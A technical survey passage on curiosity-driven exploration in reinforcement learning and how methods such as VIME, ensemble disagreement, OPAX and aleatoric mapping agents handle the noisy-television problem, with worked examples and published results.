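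VIME also trains its network much less than a full Bayesian update would require. In most tasks, it takes 500 gradient steps per round, each on 10 transitions. These 5,000 draws come from a pool of 100,000 transitions, and each transition stays in the pool for 20 rounds, so training uses it once on average before discarding it. If the widths σᵢ shrink too slowly as a result, the bonus for noise will last longer than it should. Even perfect training would give a belief based on only the latest 100,000 transitions, so the agent could become uncertain again about places it had left long ago.

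The bonus can also reflect unfinished optimization. If the network has not yet fitted data that it already has, familiar transitions still produce large errors and large gradients. VIME then rewards the agent for returning to them, although the data the network needs is already in the pool. The bonus can also persist after training has finished, because every noisy outcome still produces a nonzero gradient, and the squares of these gradients do not cancel on average even though the gradients do.

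The second NIPS reviewer also worried about building each approximate belief on the last one. The final algorithm limits this problem by using the one-step update only to compute the bonus, then training the belief on the pool with the original prior.

### A better approximation of the posterior

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference*, tested whether a more accurate belief would improve VIME. They started from natural-gradient optimizers, which keep a running estimate of how sharply the log-likelihood curves as the weights change. They showed that training with suitable random noise on the weights approximately fits a Gaussian belief, with

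covariance = (N × F + I / prior variance)⁻¹

where N is the number of training examples, F is the average curvature per example, and I is the identity matrix. The belief narrows most in the directions that the data constrains most tightly. In the example of the two weights, it would be narrow for the sum and wide for the difference.

A full covariance matrix is too large for most networks. For a layer with 32 inputs and 32 outputs, it contains about 524,000 separate numbers. Zhang and colleagues approximate it with two smaller matrices, which together contain only about 1,000. This approximation keeps correlations between weights in the same layer and drops those between layers.

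They first compared the predicted variances with those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that they treated as the ground truth. Across eight small regression datasets, the correlation ranged from 0.32 to 0.92 for independent weights and from 0.60 to 0.96 for the new belief, which did better on every dataset. The networks had only 10 hidden units and were trained on 20 examples, so the result may not hold for larger networks.

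Zhang and colleagues then used the new belief in VIME and tested it on three sparse-reward tasks, again with 10 seeds. It learned considerably faster than the original VIME on all three. They attribute this to better modelling of uncertainty, because the policy learner was the same in every run.

But the new belief also changed how well the forward model learned. In the regression tests, a network with the new belief made better predictions on most datasets than one trained with VIME's method, and it needed about half as many iterations on the two datasets with published training curves. Exploration may therefore have improved partly because the forward model fit its data sooner. When Zhang and colleagues let the networks choose which examples to label next, better variance estimates did not reliably lead to better choices. As in the original experiments, no added source of noise appears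 in the task descriptions.

### Learning the model in a smaller space

VIME predicts every number in the state, which takes a lot of computation when the state is large. *Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model* (Barron, Ben Amor and Obst, 2018) instead computes the bonus from features the agent has already learned. The agent has a network that estimates the value of each state, and the 32 features in that network's last hidden layer serve as the state for a linear Bayesian forward model. On a walking robot with 22 state variables, this reduced the multiplications for one estimate from 26,240 to 14,080.

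Each result is an average over three seeds, which is few for reinforcement learning. The paper's method solved two sparse-reward tasks faster than VIME and did slightly better on the walking robot. On a simulated ant, both methods did slightly worse than the same policy learner without an exploration bonus.

Information gain is harder to interpret in a learned feature space because the features change whenever the value network trains, so the forward model has to keep learning even if the agent sees nothing new. Barron and colleagues say that this caused no problem in practice, and that updates to the value network often reduced the forward model's error, especially early in training. They did not test whether noise in the observations would enter the features.

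### Guarantees in small worlds

A third NIPS reviewer questioned information gain as a goal. Suppose that one action gives a reward of exactly 10 and another gives an unknown reward of at most 9. A curious agent will investigate the second action, although what it learns can't change which action it should choose. A Bayesian agent that only maximized its expected reward would never investigate it.

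That ideal agent has to plan over every belief it might come to hold, which is usually intractable. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, propose a practical compromise for worlds with a finite number of states and actions, and Ma and Lee presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. Their agent keeps exact beliefs about both transitions and rewards. It computes its epistemic uncertainty E for each state and action before acting, either as the variance between its candidate models or as expected information gain. It then plans with the reward

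(1 − P) × estimated reward + P × E

where P is E divided by its largest possible value. When the agent knows little about an action, P is close to 1 and the agent mostly ignores its unreliable reward estimate. As it learns, P falls and the estimated reward takes over. An ordinary bonus would leave the estimated reward at full weight throughout.

Ma and Lee measure performance by regret, the total value the agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. With S states, A actions, T steps and a discount factor γ, which sets how much later rewards count, the regret is with high probability at most of order

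√(SAT) / (1 − γ)^1.5 + S²A / (1 − γ)²

up to logarithmic factors. Once T exceeds about S³A / (1 − γ), the first term dominates and matches the best that any algorithm can achieve. With 5 states, 2 actions and γ = 0.95, that takes about 5,000 steps. With 400 states and γ = 0.99, it takes about 13 billion. Ma and Lee prove a similar bound on the number of steps at which the agent's policy is clearly worse than the best one.

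These first proofs set E to 1/√n, a plain visit-count bonus. To extend them to Bayesian beliefs, Ma and Lee require E to shrink at the same rate. Expected information gain shrinks as 1/n in small worlds, so they take its square root. They also require that the agent's predictions either stay close to the observed averages or differ from the truth only by ordinary sampling error plus a bias from the prior. For the near-optimal bounds, the prior's bias and its predicted rewards must also stay within fixed limits.

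One prior that qualifies combines a Dirichlet distribution over next states, the many-outcome version of the Beta belief about the television, with a normal distribution over the average reward. But the normal distribution assumes that the agent already knows how noisy the rewards are. With a Normal-Gamma prior, the agent learns the noise level too, but Ma and Lee prove that the argument can then fail. If the rewards barely vary, the estimated noise can drop to zero, which makes the epistemic uncertainty drop to zero too, so the agent may stop exploring too early. They say that small prior parameters reduce the problem, and they use the Normal-Gamma prior in their experiments because it adapts to different amounts of noise.

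They also construct a choice between two actions in which the agent starts out confident and wrong. With high probability, it keeps choosing the worse action indefinitely. The bonus is too small to correct the agent's mistaken belief, which is the opposite of the noisy-television problem.

On a standard five-state task, the new agent earned an average of 3,473 over 500 runs, against 3,465 for an older method with an added variance bonus, a gap smaller than the standard error. A harder task more closely resembles the noisy-television problem. In its random version, one corner of a grid gives a noisy reward that averages 1, while another gives a reward that is pure noise, averaging 0. The agent could keep returning to the second corner, but with a more exploratory prior it solved the task in every run. The noise in this task affects the reward rather than the observations, and the agent's model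 includes a parameter for it.

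## Disagreement among an ensemble of forward models

An agent can estimate the variance term in its squared error by training several forward models on the same task and measuring how much their predictions differ. This measure is called ensemble disagreement. Each model is an ordinary network trained to reduce its prediction error, so the agent does not need VIME's prior or approximate Bayesian update.

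*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) used this spread as an exploration bonus. The idea came from query by committee, a 1992 method for choosing which examples to label. The method trains several classifiers on the same problem and selects the examples on which they disagree most.

### Five models and one average

The agent trains five forward models on the transitions it has collected. Each model starts from different random weights and trains on its own bootstrap sample, a random draw with replacement from the shared pool. A bootstrap sample as large as the pool misses about 37% of the transitions and repeats others. The bonus for a state and action is

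bonus = average over models of (model's prediction − average prediction)²

summed over all the features in the prediction. In the games and mazes, these features come from a network with fixed random weights.

The models' predictions differ in unfamiliar places, where none of them has relevant data, and agree in familiar, predictable places, where they all predict the correct outcome. They should also eventually agree where outcomes are noisy, because a model that minimises squared error does best by predicting the average outcome. For the fair-coin television, all five models settle near one half, so the bonus goes to zero even though their prediction errors do not.

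The agent has to compare the models' predictions, not their errors. If the outcome is 0 and two models predict +1 and −1, their squared errors are equal even though their predictions are far apart. Pathak and colleagues tried the variance of the errors as a bonus, and it did much worse on Atari games than the variance of the predictions.

They also hoped to handle things that are hard to predict but not random. Their example is a robot arm that moves a bunch of keys. Because it is so hard to predict where every key will land, a robot with a prediction-error bonus could play with the keys forever. Five models that all fail to learn the details should settle on similar rough averages, and the robot would move on. But it would also move on if a better model could have learned how the keys move, because disagreement is low both when the models are accurate and when they share the same bias.

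### Digits, a maze and sticky controls

The simplest test used pictures of handwritten digits. The agent saw a 0 or a 1. A 0 always led to another picture of a 0, while a 1 led to a picture of a random digit from 2 to 9. Prediction error stayed higher for the 1s even after the models had converged, but disagreement among the models fell almost to zero for both digits.

The agent could not choose its starting digit, so this experiment tests the bonus and not the behaviour it would produce. The noise is also fairly easy to average, since it consists of only eight kinds of picture.

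A harder test used the 3D maze of Burda and colleagues, with its television and remote control. In addition to its bonus, the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Disagreement worked about as well as prediction error without the television, and better when the television was present.

The third test was a set of Atari games with sticky controls, which repeated the agent's previous action half the time. The agents received only the bonus, and Pathak and colleagues judged their exploration by the game score. Disagreement did better than the earlier prediction-error methods, although in *Pong* it started more slowly than one of them. It also did better than a single network that produces varied predictions by switching off random units (dropout), which takes less computation than an ensemble. In ordinary Atari games, disagreement was as good as the earlier methods or slightly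 better.

Sticky controls allow only two actions at each step, so this noise is also easier to average than static. The maze was the only one of the three tests that gave the agent a device for producing new random images on demand.

### Following the gradient of the bonus

Disagreement depends only on the current state, the action and the five models, so the agent can compute it before acting, whereas prediction error requires the next observation. The agent can also compute how disagreement would change if the action were slightly different. Pathak and colleagues used this gradient to train the policy directly. The usual alternative is a method such as REINFORCE, which tries actions and makes those that led to high reward more likely.

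They did this only over short horizons, because over longer ones the models must predict from their own predictions. In a simulation with one object on a table, a robot arm learned to touch the object about ten times faster with the gradient than with REINFORCE.

They then trained a real arm with three objects in front of it. The arm chose among about 1.6 million combinations of location, angle, and pushing or grasping. After 700 interactions, they tested each policy for 80 steps on objects the robot had never handled. The disagreement policy interacted with an object about 67% of the time, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for a prediction-error policy.

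The last comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus, because the disagreement policy learned from the gradient while the prediction-error policy learned with REINFORCE, which had been far slower in simulation. The prediction-error policy did much worse than random, probably because its training failed. Pathak and colleagues write that it seems to have collapsed.

### A fading bonus can still favour noise

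Disagreement eventually disappears because the models converge on the same average, but noise in the outcomes affects how long this takes. Suppose each model predicts the average of its own independent sample of n outcomes of a transition. If the noise has variance σ², each prediction has variance σ²/n. Disagreement therefore shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of visits, from a starting level set by the noise.

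Compare a very noisy television that the agent has watched 1,000 times with a quiet transition that it has tried once.

| | Television | Quiet transition |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance σ² | 100 | 0.01 |
| Visits n | 1,000 | 1 |
| Disagreement σ²/n | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Fall in disagreement after one more visit | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| ½ ln(1 + disagreement / σ²) | 0.0005 | 0.35 |

The television's bonus is still ten times that of the quiet transition. An agent that always chose the larger bonus would keep watching the television until it had seen it 10,000 times, when the two bonuses would be equal. From then on, even as both bonuses went to zero, it would watch the television about 10,000 times for every further visit to the quiet transition.

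The disagreement bonus correctly reflects that the television's average is less certain in absolute terms, but another viewing would hardly improve the estimate. The fourth row of the table shows that one more visit to the quiet transition reduces disagreement 50 times as much as one more viewing of the television.

The last row shows the expected information gain, which measures how much a single outcome could reveal by comparing the disagreement with the noise. Because the disagreement is σ²/n, the noise cancels and leaves ½ ln(1 + 1/n), which depends only on the number of visits. The same formula gave 0.0050 nats for the gauge after 100 readings. The bonus for the quiet transition is now about 700 times the bonus for the television.

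The example assumes that the outcome is a single number, that the noise is normal and its size is known, and that nothing the models learn elsewhere helps them here. A bonus that averages over five models would be 4/5 of the values shown for both transitions. The least realistic assumption is that every model has its own independent data. Real ensembles share one pool, so all the models that train on the single quiet outcome train on the same number and may make identical predictions. Resampling the television's 1,000 outcomes would still give a disagreement of about 0.1, so sharing the data can widen the gap between the two transitions.

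### OPAX and the ratio of uncertainties

Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, built an exploration method, OPAX, around this ratio. Its goal is to learn a model of a whole system that can later serve many different tasks. The agent plans a sequence of actions that maximises the sum, over steps and state variables, of

log(1 + epistemic variance / noise variance)

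They prove that half this sum is an upper bound on the information gain of the whole sequence. The bound can exceed the actual gain because when two steps reveal the same fact, the sum counts it twice.

OPAX plans optimistically while its dynamics model is still uncertain. At each step, the planner can pick any next state within the model's confidence interval, and it picks the one that would yield the most information. If the dynamics follow a Gaussian process with a suitable kernel, Sukhija and colleagues prove that epistemic uncertainty converges to zero in every state and action the agent can reach. The proof requires confidence intervals that contain the true dynamics with high probability. A Gaussian process provides these under the paper's assumptions, but an ensemble of neural networks is not guaranteed to.

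The experiments covered simulated systems with 2 to 58 state variables. On a pendulum, planned exploration reduced the model's uncertainty faster than random actions. When the model was an ensemble, OPAX reached slightly lower uncertainty than planners without the optimistic step. In a construction task with a robot arm and four blocks, OPAX matched the best of the other methods at pick-and-place, throwing and flipping.

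These experiments do not test whether dividing by the noise keeps an agent from being drawn to a noisy television. Sukhija and colleagues assume noise of the same size everywhere, and the construction task has no noise. With constant noise, the ratio for one state variable is the disagreement divided by a fixed number, so both bonuses rank transitions in the same order. In their comparison, plain summed disagreement performed about as well as the ratio. They write that the ratio extends naturally to heteroscedastic noise, where it should matter, but they don't test it.

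With heteroscedastic noise, the agent would also have to estimate the denominator. It cannot tell from a single visit to the quiet transition whether the noise variance is 0.01 or 100, so it has to infer the variance from similar transitions, and a wrong estimate changes the bonus directly.

### Comparing whole predicted distributions

An ensemble can also avoid the bias towards noise if each model predicts a full probability distribution. For the television, the five models' average predictions are about 0.3 apart, but each distribution has a standard deviation of 10, so the distributions nearly coincide. For the quiet transition, the averages are about 0.1 apart and the standard deviation is also about 0.1, so the distributions are much easier to tell apart.

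Shyam and colleagues used this comparison in *Model-Based Active Exploration* (MAX). As Sukhija and colleagues describe it, MAX trains an ensemble of networks that each predict a normal distribution, and rewards transitions for the information they would give about which model is right. Caron and colleagues equate this expected information gain with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much several distributions differ. Unlike a variance of means, this divergence would reward the agent for reading the gauge whose two candidate models have the same mean.

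With M equally weighted models, this measure cannot exceed ln M, or 1.61 nats for five models, because an observation can at most identify one of them. The bonus is at this maximum wherever the models' predictions no longer overlap, however far apart they are, whereas the variance of the means has no upper limit.

Plan2Explore, introduced by Sekar and colleagues in 2020, plans towards disagreement in a latent space, a compact representation that the agent learns from its observations. According to Sukhija and colleagues, it links disagreement to information gain, but its bonus is the disagreement itself, without the logarithm or the division by noise. The two bonuses give the same ranking if the noise has the same size throughout the latent space. Otherwise, the television example applies to Plan2Explore too.

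When the agent plans, it also matters where it measures disagreement. Sukhija and colleagues warn against comparing whole imagined trajectories, as one earlier method did, because two trajectories can diverge even if the models are identical. Noise alone can cause this, and so can an unstable system such as a pole balanced on its end.

### Planning with expected information gain

Caron and colleagues combined the whole-distribution bonus with planning in PTS-BE (predictive trajectory sampling with Bayesian exploration). The ensemble predicts the next state and the reward. From the current state, the agent simulates several trajectories, adds the expected information gain at each step, and trains its policy on this simulated experience, so it can learn to seek out places it has never visited.

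They tested it on a version of the car-in-a-valley task with noise that was larger at high speeds and near the bottom of the valley. Under a random policy, expected information gain moved towards zero as the models learned, while prediction error and predictive entropy levelled off at higher values. They then compared expected information gain with predictive entropy, which includes the noise, by letting agents explore for 1,000 steps, with 20 runs per setting.

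| Bonus used for planning | Runs solved, constant noise | Runs solved, heteroscedastic noise |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Predictive entropy | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Information gain clearly did better, but most of its advantage also appeared with constant noise. Constant noise should add about the same amount to every transition's entropy and leave the ranking almost unchanged. When the noise varied, the gap grew only from 7 runs to 10, too small a change to attribute to separating noise from ignorance. Caron and colleagues point out that approximation errors can distort entropy even with constant noise. A bonus that stays above zero can also discourage an agent from ending an episode.

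Planning made a large difference. Agents that received the same bonuses without planning never solved the constant-noise version within the 1,000 steps. In four simulated point mazes, planning without a bonus did not help much either, and agents that combined the two reached the goal fastest. Their lead was smallest in the obstacle-free open maze. In two mazes with a simulated ant, only agents that combined planning with a bonus reached the goal in both mazes, though the ant also received a dense task reward to encourage walking.

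Caron and colleagues compared the ensemble with Gaussian processes in a corridor of 50 states. Gaussian processes give exact beliefs under their assumptions but require a lot of computation on large datasets. They did only marginally better, which suggests that the ensemble's approximate beliefs were good enough for that task, whose state is a single position. The main experiments do not include the variance of the means as a bonus, so they do not show how much the agent gains by comparing whole distributions.

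### Disagreement about the distant future

All these bonuses concern the next step. In *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (Ramesh, Kirsch and colleagues, 2022), the agent instead predicts sums over many future steps. A fixed random network turns each observation into 128 numbers, and the agent predicts each number's discounted future total under its current policy. If the discount factor is zero, only the current observation counts, and the task is the same as in random network distillation.

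A longer horizon adds noise, because future totals depend on chance events in the environment and on the policy's random choices. The bonus is therefore the predictors' average squared error multiplied by the variance among their predictions. It falls to zero once the predictors agree, even if they are still inaccurate.

But multiplying by the error strengthens the bias towards noise. In the television example, the product is about 10 for the television and 0.0002 for the quiet transition. The television's bonus is then 50,000 times the quiet transition's, compared with 10 times under disagreement alone.

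The main test was a "diabolical lock" with 100 columns. In each column, only one of ten actions keeps the agent alive, and that action carries a small penalty. The reward comes at the end, which random actions would reach with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. After 20 million frames, the new method had reached the last column in all ten runs, while random network distillation reached column 46 on average. The observations were noisy and the transitions partly random, but dying made the future predictable, so the agent had a reason to stay alive.

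Besides the ensemble difference, the new method also looks further ahead and has a memory. Ramesh and colleagues removed components one at a time in a separate grid-world task. Performance fell when they removed the variance term, which mattered more than the memory at the default horizon.

Two predictors usually worked as well as four, six or eight. This is surprising, because two independent predictions of a single number can easily be close by luck. In about 8% of cases, their measured variance would be less than a hundredth of the true value, compared with about 0.02% for five predictors. Two may have been enough because there were 128 separate predictions, and two predictors are unlikely to agree on all of them by luck.

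### Agreement without knowledge

Disagreement measures an agent's ignorance only if that ignorance makes the models differ, and shared data can prevent this. Suppose a door has a 1% chance of opening on each try. After 20 tries, there is an 82% chance that it has never opened. If it hasn't, every bootstrap sample contains only failures, so all five models learn to predict that the door stays shut, and their disagreement is close to zero. But a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the door's chance of opening would still expect to gain 0.019 nats of information from another try, about four times the expected gain from the two-picture television after 100 flips.

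Networks with the same architecture and training method may also extrapolate in the same way to places where they have no data. The networks would then disagree little about a new room, and the agent would have little reason to enter it. In the extreme case, Furutanpey and Dustdar's system, the networks became almost identical.

The opposite failure occurs when the models never converge. The argument that they settle on the same average depends on many samples of the same situation, but a television with a million pictures almost never shows the same one twice. If the models treat each picture as a new state, they have hardly any data about what follows it, so they keep disagreeing. To agree, they must learn that the current picture doesn't help predict the next one. The maze experiment suggests that this can happen, but in tests on *Super Mario Bros.*, an added source of noise trapped agents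 that used ensemble disagreement.

### Random priors and value bonuses

One remedy for early agreement is to give each member its own fixed random network, called a random prior, and add its output to that of a trainable network. Where there is data, the trainable network learns to cancel the fixed one. Elsewhere, much of the fixed network's output remains, so the members' predictions differ.

Random priors became well known through Bootstrapped DQN, which keeps an ensemble of value functions (estimates of future reward) and follows one for a whole episode. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White, 2026) shows why the fixed networks eventually cancel out when the policy doesn't change. Random priors don't solve the door problem, because members that fit the same 20 failures exactly still agree about the door. Different architectures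 would also make members less likely to all extrapolate in the same way, but they wouldn't change the data either.

Wahab and colleagues propose a related method, VBE, to encourage an agent to try an action for the first time, which bonuses paid after the fact, like VIME's, do not do. VBE adds a bonus directly to the estimated value when the agent chooses an action:

chosen action = the one with the largest (estimated value + c × bonus)

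where c sets the strength of exploration.

The bonus comes from random functions f, each of which assigns a value to every state and action. For each f, a second network g tries to learn these values from experience. Its reward for moving from state s and action a to the next state s′ and action a′ is

f(s, a) − γ f(s′, a′)

where γ is the discount factor. When these rewards are added up along a trajectory, all the later terms cancel and leave f(s, a), so f is the correct answer. The bonus is the largest gap between any g and its f. For an untried action, this gap is likely to be large from the start.

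The bonus is strictly an error and not a disagreement, but unlike an ordinary prediction error it need not retain any noise. If e is the gap g − f, the correction that g receives after each transition is

γ e(s′, a′) − e(s, a)

Once the gaps are zero, this correction is zero regardless of which next state occurs. Because f and g are networks of the same kind, g can in principle match f exactly, however complicated the environment is. A stream of new pictures could still cause trouble if g has a large gap on each one, because that gap would affect the value of pressing the remote control.

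Wahab and colleagues tested how much of a grid an agent would visit without any task reward. In a grid with 1,275 reachable states, VBE visited all of them within 10,000 episodes, even with a single pair of networks. Bootstrapped DQN with random priors fully covered smaller grids but not this one, and random network distillation did not fully cover a grid of any size. A version of VBE that learned f directly, without passing values back from later states, explored less.

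VBE also learned fastest on four standard control tasks, two of which include random movement. On six Atari games, with three runs each, it outperformed Bootstrapped DQN and roughly matched random network distillation. None of these tasks includes a television. Wahab and colleagues found that the bonus always went to zero in their experiments, but they know of no theory that guarantees this while the policy is changing.

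## Predicting the noise and subtracting it from the error

Ensembles estimate the reducible part of the prediction error directly, but they require training several networks. An agent can instead subtract the noise it expects from the total error. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' aleatoric mapping agents (AMA), presented at ICML 2022, do this with a single forward model.

The forward model has two output heads on top of shared layers. For each number y in the next observation, the mean head outputs a prediction p, and the variance head outputs a prediction v of the squared error (y − p)². Both predictions depend on the state and the action, so the model can represent heteroscedastic noise, including noise that the agent's own actions switch on.

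Training uses a loss that Kendall and Gal proposed for computer vision in 2017:

loss = (y − p)² / v + λ log v

summed over all the numbers in the observation. Predicting a large v makes an error less costly, but it also raises the second term, which stops the model from predicting high variance everywhere. The weight λ sets the price of predicting variance. With λ = 1, minimising this loss fits a normal distribution with mean p and variance v. The bonus is

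bonus = (y − p)² − ηv

where η controls how much of the predicted variance the agent subtracts.

*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, starts by splitting squared error into noise, squared bias and variance. The variance head is meant to estimate the noise term, so that subtracting it from the error removes the agent's attraction to noise.

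They compare their bonus to the method in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Robaglia and colleagues, 2019), which separates the two kinds of uncertainty in predictions of total future reward. That method trains two networks to predict the whole spread of possible totals. It counts the difference between their predictions as epistemic uncertainty and the spread they share as aleatoric. AMA has only one network, which estimates only the noise, and it treats the remaining error as epistemic.

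### The digit test

The first experiment reused the handwritten-digit test of Pathak and colleagues, in which the next picture is predictable after a 0 and random after a 1. Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained one network with squared error and another with the two-headed loss, setting η = λ = 1.

The squared-error network kept producing a much larger bonus for the 1s. The two-headed network predicted high variance across most of the image after a 1, and its bonus became about equal for both digits. Ensemble disagreement had succeeded on this test in the same way.

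But the only predictable transition in the test was copying a picture, and both networks had a direct connection from input to output that made copying easy. The test had no transition that was predictable but hard to learn, so a variance head that treated all error as noise, including learnable error, would also pass.

### The bonus after training settles

The AMA paper doesn't work out what the bonus becomes once training has settled, but the answer follows from the loss. Take one number in the observation, hold the mean head fixed, and let m be its average squared error for a given state and action. The average loss is m/v + λ log v. Its slope with respect to v is −m/v² + λ/v, which is zero when

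v = m/λ

Substituting this into the bonus gives

average settled bonus = (1 − η/λ) × m

Here m is the whole remaining error, which is the noise plus the squared gap between the predicted mean and the true mean. If η = λ, the average bonus is zero, regardless of how much of the error is noise. If η is smaller than λ, the agent still receives a fraction of the ordinary prediction-error bonus, so it is still drawn to noise. If η is larger than λ, the bonus is negative, so the agent avoids noise.

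A simple forward model has a squared error of 0.25 on both the fair-coin television and the lamp that lights on every second press. With λ = 1, a converged variance head predicts a variance of 0.25 for both, so AMA treats the model's bias on the lamp as noise.

The agent can still earn a bonus in a new place, because the variance head has not yet been trained there. Suppose the agent enters a new room where its squared error is 0.25. If it has seen only quiet corridors and the variance head carries over a prediction of 0.01, the bonus with η = 1 is 0.24. If it has spent most of its time in front of the television and the variance head carries over a prediction of 0.25, the bonus is zero. The bonus measures how much the error exceeds the predicted error, so it depends on how the variance head generalises.

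The bonus also depends on which head learns faster. If the variance head takes 50 visits to match the typical error and the mean head takes 1,000 visits to remove it, most of the bonus disappears after about 50 visits, when the mean head still has most of its learning left. The bonus may fall slightly below zero as the mean head improves, because the variance head learned from earlier, larger errors.

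### Checking the formula against the published settings

Mavor-Parker and colleagues varied η and λ in *Super Mario Bros.* and in Minigrid, a set of small grid worlds. They measured how far the agent got in *Super Mario Bros.* and counted the new states it visited in Minigrid. In both environments, one action switched on a noisy television. The fourth column of the table shows the settled bonus, calculated from the formula.

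| Environment | η | λ | 1 − η/λ | Result without television | Result with television |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mario* | 2 | 10 | 0.8 | 1092 | 451 |
| *Mario* | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 568 | 516 |
| *Mario* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 725 | 814 |
| *Mario* | 2 | 1 | −1 | 616 | 715 |
| *Mario* | 2 | 0.1 | −19 | 598 | 641 |
| Minigrid | 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 44 | 3 |
| Minigrid | 1 | 1 | 0 | 85 | 5 |
| Minigrid | 0.5 | 0.1 | −4 | 100 | 70 |
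| Minigrid | 1 | 0.1 | −9 | 100 | 92 |
| Minigrid | 2 | 0.1 | −19 | 115 | 107 |

In *Mario*, the formula correctly predicts the direction of the effect in all five cases. The television hurt the agent only in the two settings where the settled bonus is positive, and hurt it most in the setting where the bonus is closest to ordinary prediction error. That setting also gave the best result without the television. However, the published table has no error bars, so the drop from 568 to 516 could be due to chance.

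In Minigrid, the formula fails at η = λ = 1. The number of new states fell from 85 to 5, although the television should have had no lasting attraction. The agent resisted the television well only when η was at least ten times λ. Mavor-Parker and colleagues attribute this to the observations, which are mostly empty and make the network less likely to predict variance. If so, the variance head had not reached the value the formula assumes.

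Clipping may also have contributed. In the main Minigrid experiments, AMA clipped the bonus to between 0 and 1, which sets negative bonuses to zero but keeps positive ones. The agent then gets a positive average bonus from noise even if the bonus would average zero without clipping. For a single normally distributed number and η = λ, clipping at zero leaves an average bonus of 0.48 times the noise variance. At η = 10λ the average is only 0.003 times the variance, because the squared error rarely exceeds ten times its average. Real observations contain many numbers, whose fluctuations partly cancel, so the effect would be smaller. The runs in the table also used an early version of the code, which may have treated the bonus differently.

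The main *Mario* experiments used η = 2 and λ = 1, which Mavor-Parker and colleagues describe as doubling the punishment for aleatoric uncertainty. AMA succeeded against an added television, where several other methods failed, but it did so with a penalty that should make the agent avoid noise, whereas subtracting exactly the noise would make the agent indifferent to it.

### When learnable error looks like noise

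A variance head can do more than mislabel learnable error. It can also slow down the learning that would remove it. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, studied the likelihood loss with λ = 1, without any exploring agent. During training, the pull of each example on the predicted mean is proportional to

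(p − y) / v

Because v rises and falls with the model's error, the pull is weak where the model predicts badly and strong where it predicts well. Training therefore concentrates on examples that the network already fits. AMA's weight λ doesn't change this balance, because it scales every settled v by the same factor.

Seitzer and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a sine curve with an amplitude of 0.4 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A network trained on plain squared error fitted the curve in about 100,000 updates. A network trained with the likelihood loss still hadn't fitted part of the curve after 10 million. This network first found roughly the best straight line and predicted enough variance to account for the remaining error. It then fitted one part of the curve, and v shrank there.

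Where the network predicts a flat line, the average squared error is about 0.08, compared with 0.0001 where it has learned the curve. A typical error where it has learned the curve therefore affects training about 28 times as strongly as a typical error where it hasn't. More data of the same kind would not help much, because training gives so little weight to the examples the network needs.

Seitzer and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained networks to predict how an object would slide in response to an agent's actions. Networks trained with the likelihood loss fitted easy examples very accurately and assigned high variance to a fraction of the data. Seitzer and colleagues found that these high-variance examples were the most important ones because they captured physical interactions. An AMA agent with such a model could lose its bonus for touching the object before it had learned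 what touching does.

Their remedy multiplies each example's loss by v^β, treating v as a constant in this factor. At β = 0 this is the original loss, and at β = 1 the mean head trains as if on plain squared error. Setting β to 0.5 usually gave the best balance between accurate means and accurate variances. On the sliding task, it reduced the typical prediction error from 0.0192 to 0.0064, and on a harder task with a simulated robot arm, from 0.00163 to 0.00096.

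This would help the mean head of an AMA agent to learn, but the variance head's target would still be the whole remaining error. Until the mean head had finished learning, v would still include learnable error, and the agent would subtract it. Seitzer and colleagues also say that no loss is right for every task, because a high predicted variance may come from real noise, which a model can reasonably ignore, or from a difficult example that it needs to fit.

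A variance head doesn't always fail this way. In an appendix, Mavor-Parker and colleagues simulated a corridor with one stretch where the signal followed a sine curve and another where it was random. The predicted variance fell towards zero on the sine curve and stayed high on the random stretch. They also dropped a standard penalty on large network weights because it didn't improve results. In the earlier version, they suggested that the penalty might have absorbed some epistemic uncertainty.

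They acknowledge that the method isn't guaranteed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty cleanly. They also warn that predicted variances may be unreliable for unfamiliar data, so the bonus could become less reliable as an agent moves further into new territory. This is a serious limitation because exploration bonuses matter most there. In practice, they found that randomness in the policy helped offset misleading bonuses, as did clipping in Minigrid. They suggest that limiting how much the policy could change per update may have helped in the video games.

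### Explaining the outcome in hindsight

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec et al., 2022) avoids estimating the size of the noise. Its example is a bet on the roll of a hidden die. A player who bets on 6 and loses could not have predicted the loss, but can work out afterwards that the die showed a number from 1 to 5, which explains the loss under the rules. A player who doesn't know the rules couldn't make sense of the loss even afterwards, and so still has something to learn.

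Any random transition can be written as

next state = f(state, action, z)

where f is a fixed function and z is a random number, or list of numbers, that does not depend on the state or action. Their agent learns both parts. After each transition, one network, the generator, looks at the state, the action and the outcome, and proposes a value of z. Another network, the reconstructor, uses the state, the action and z to reproduce the outcome. The bonus is

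bonus = w × reconstruction error + dependence of z on the state and action

where w is a weight.

Without the dependence term, the generator could copy the whole outcome into z. The reconstructor would then make no errors, and the agent would earn no bonus anywhere. The term penalizes z for containing anything that the agent could have predicted. An untried lever that always gives 1 therefore still earns a bonus, because either the reconstructor gets the outcome wrong, or z contains the outcome and the agent's action can be inferred from z.

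When different places have different amounts of noise, the generator has to produce a z that gives no clue about where the agent is. For example, one television might show picture 1 half the time and another might show it 90% of the time. If z were just the picture number, it would give a clue about which television the agent was watching. Instead, when picture 1 appears, the generator can draw z at random between 0 and 0.5 for the first television and between 0 and 0.9 for the second. When picture 0 appears, it draws z from the rest of the range up to 1. This spreads z evenly between 0 and 1 for both televisions, and the reconstructor can still work out the picture.

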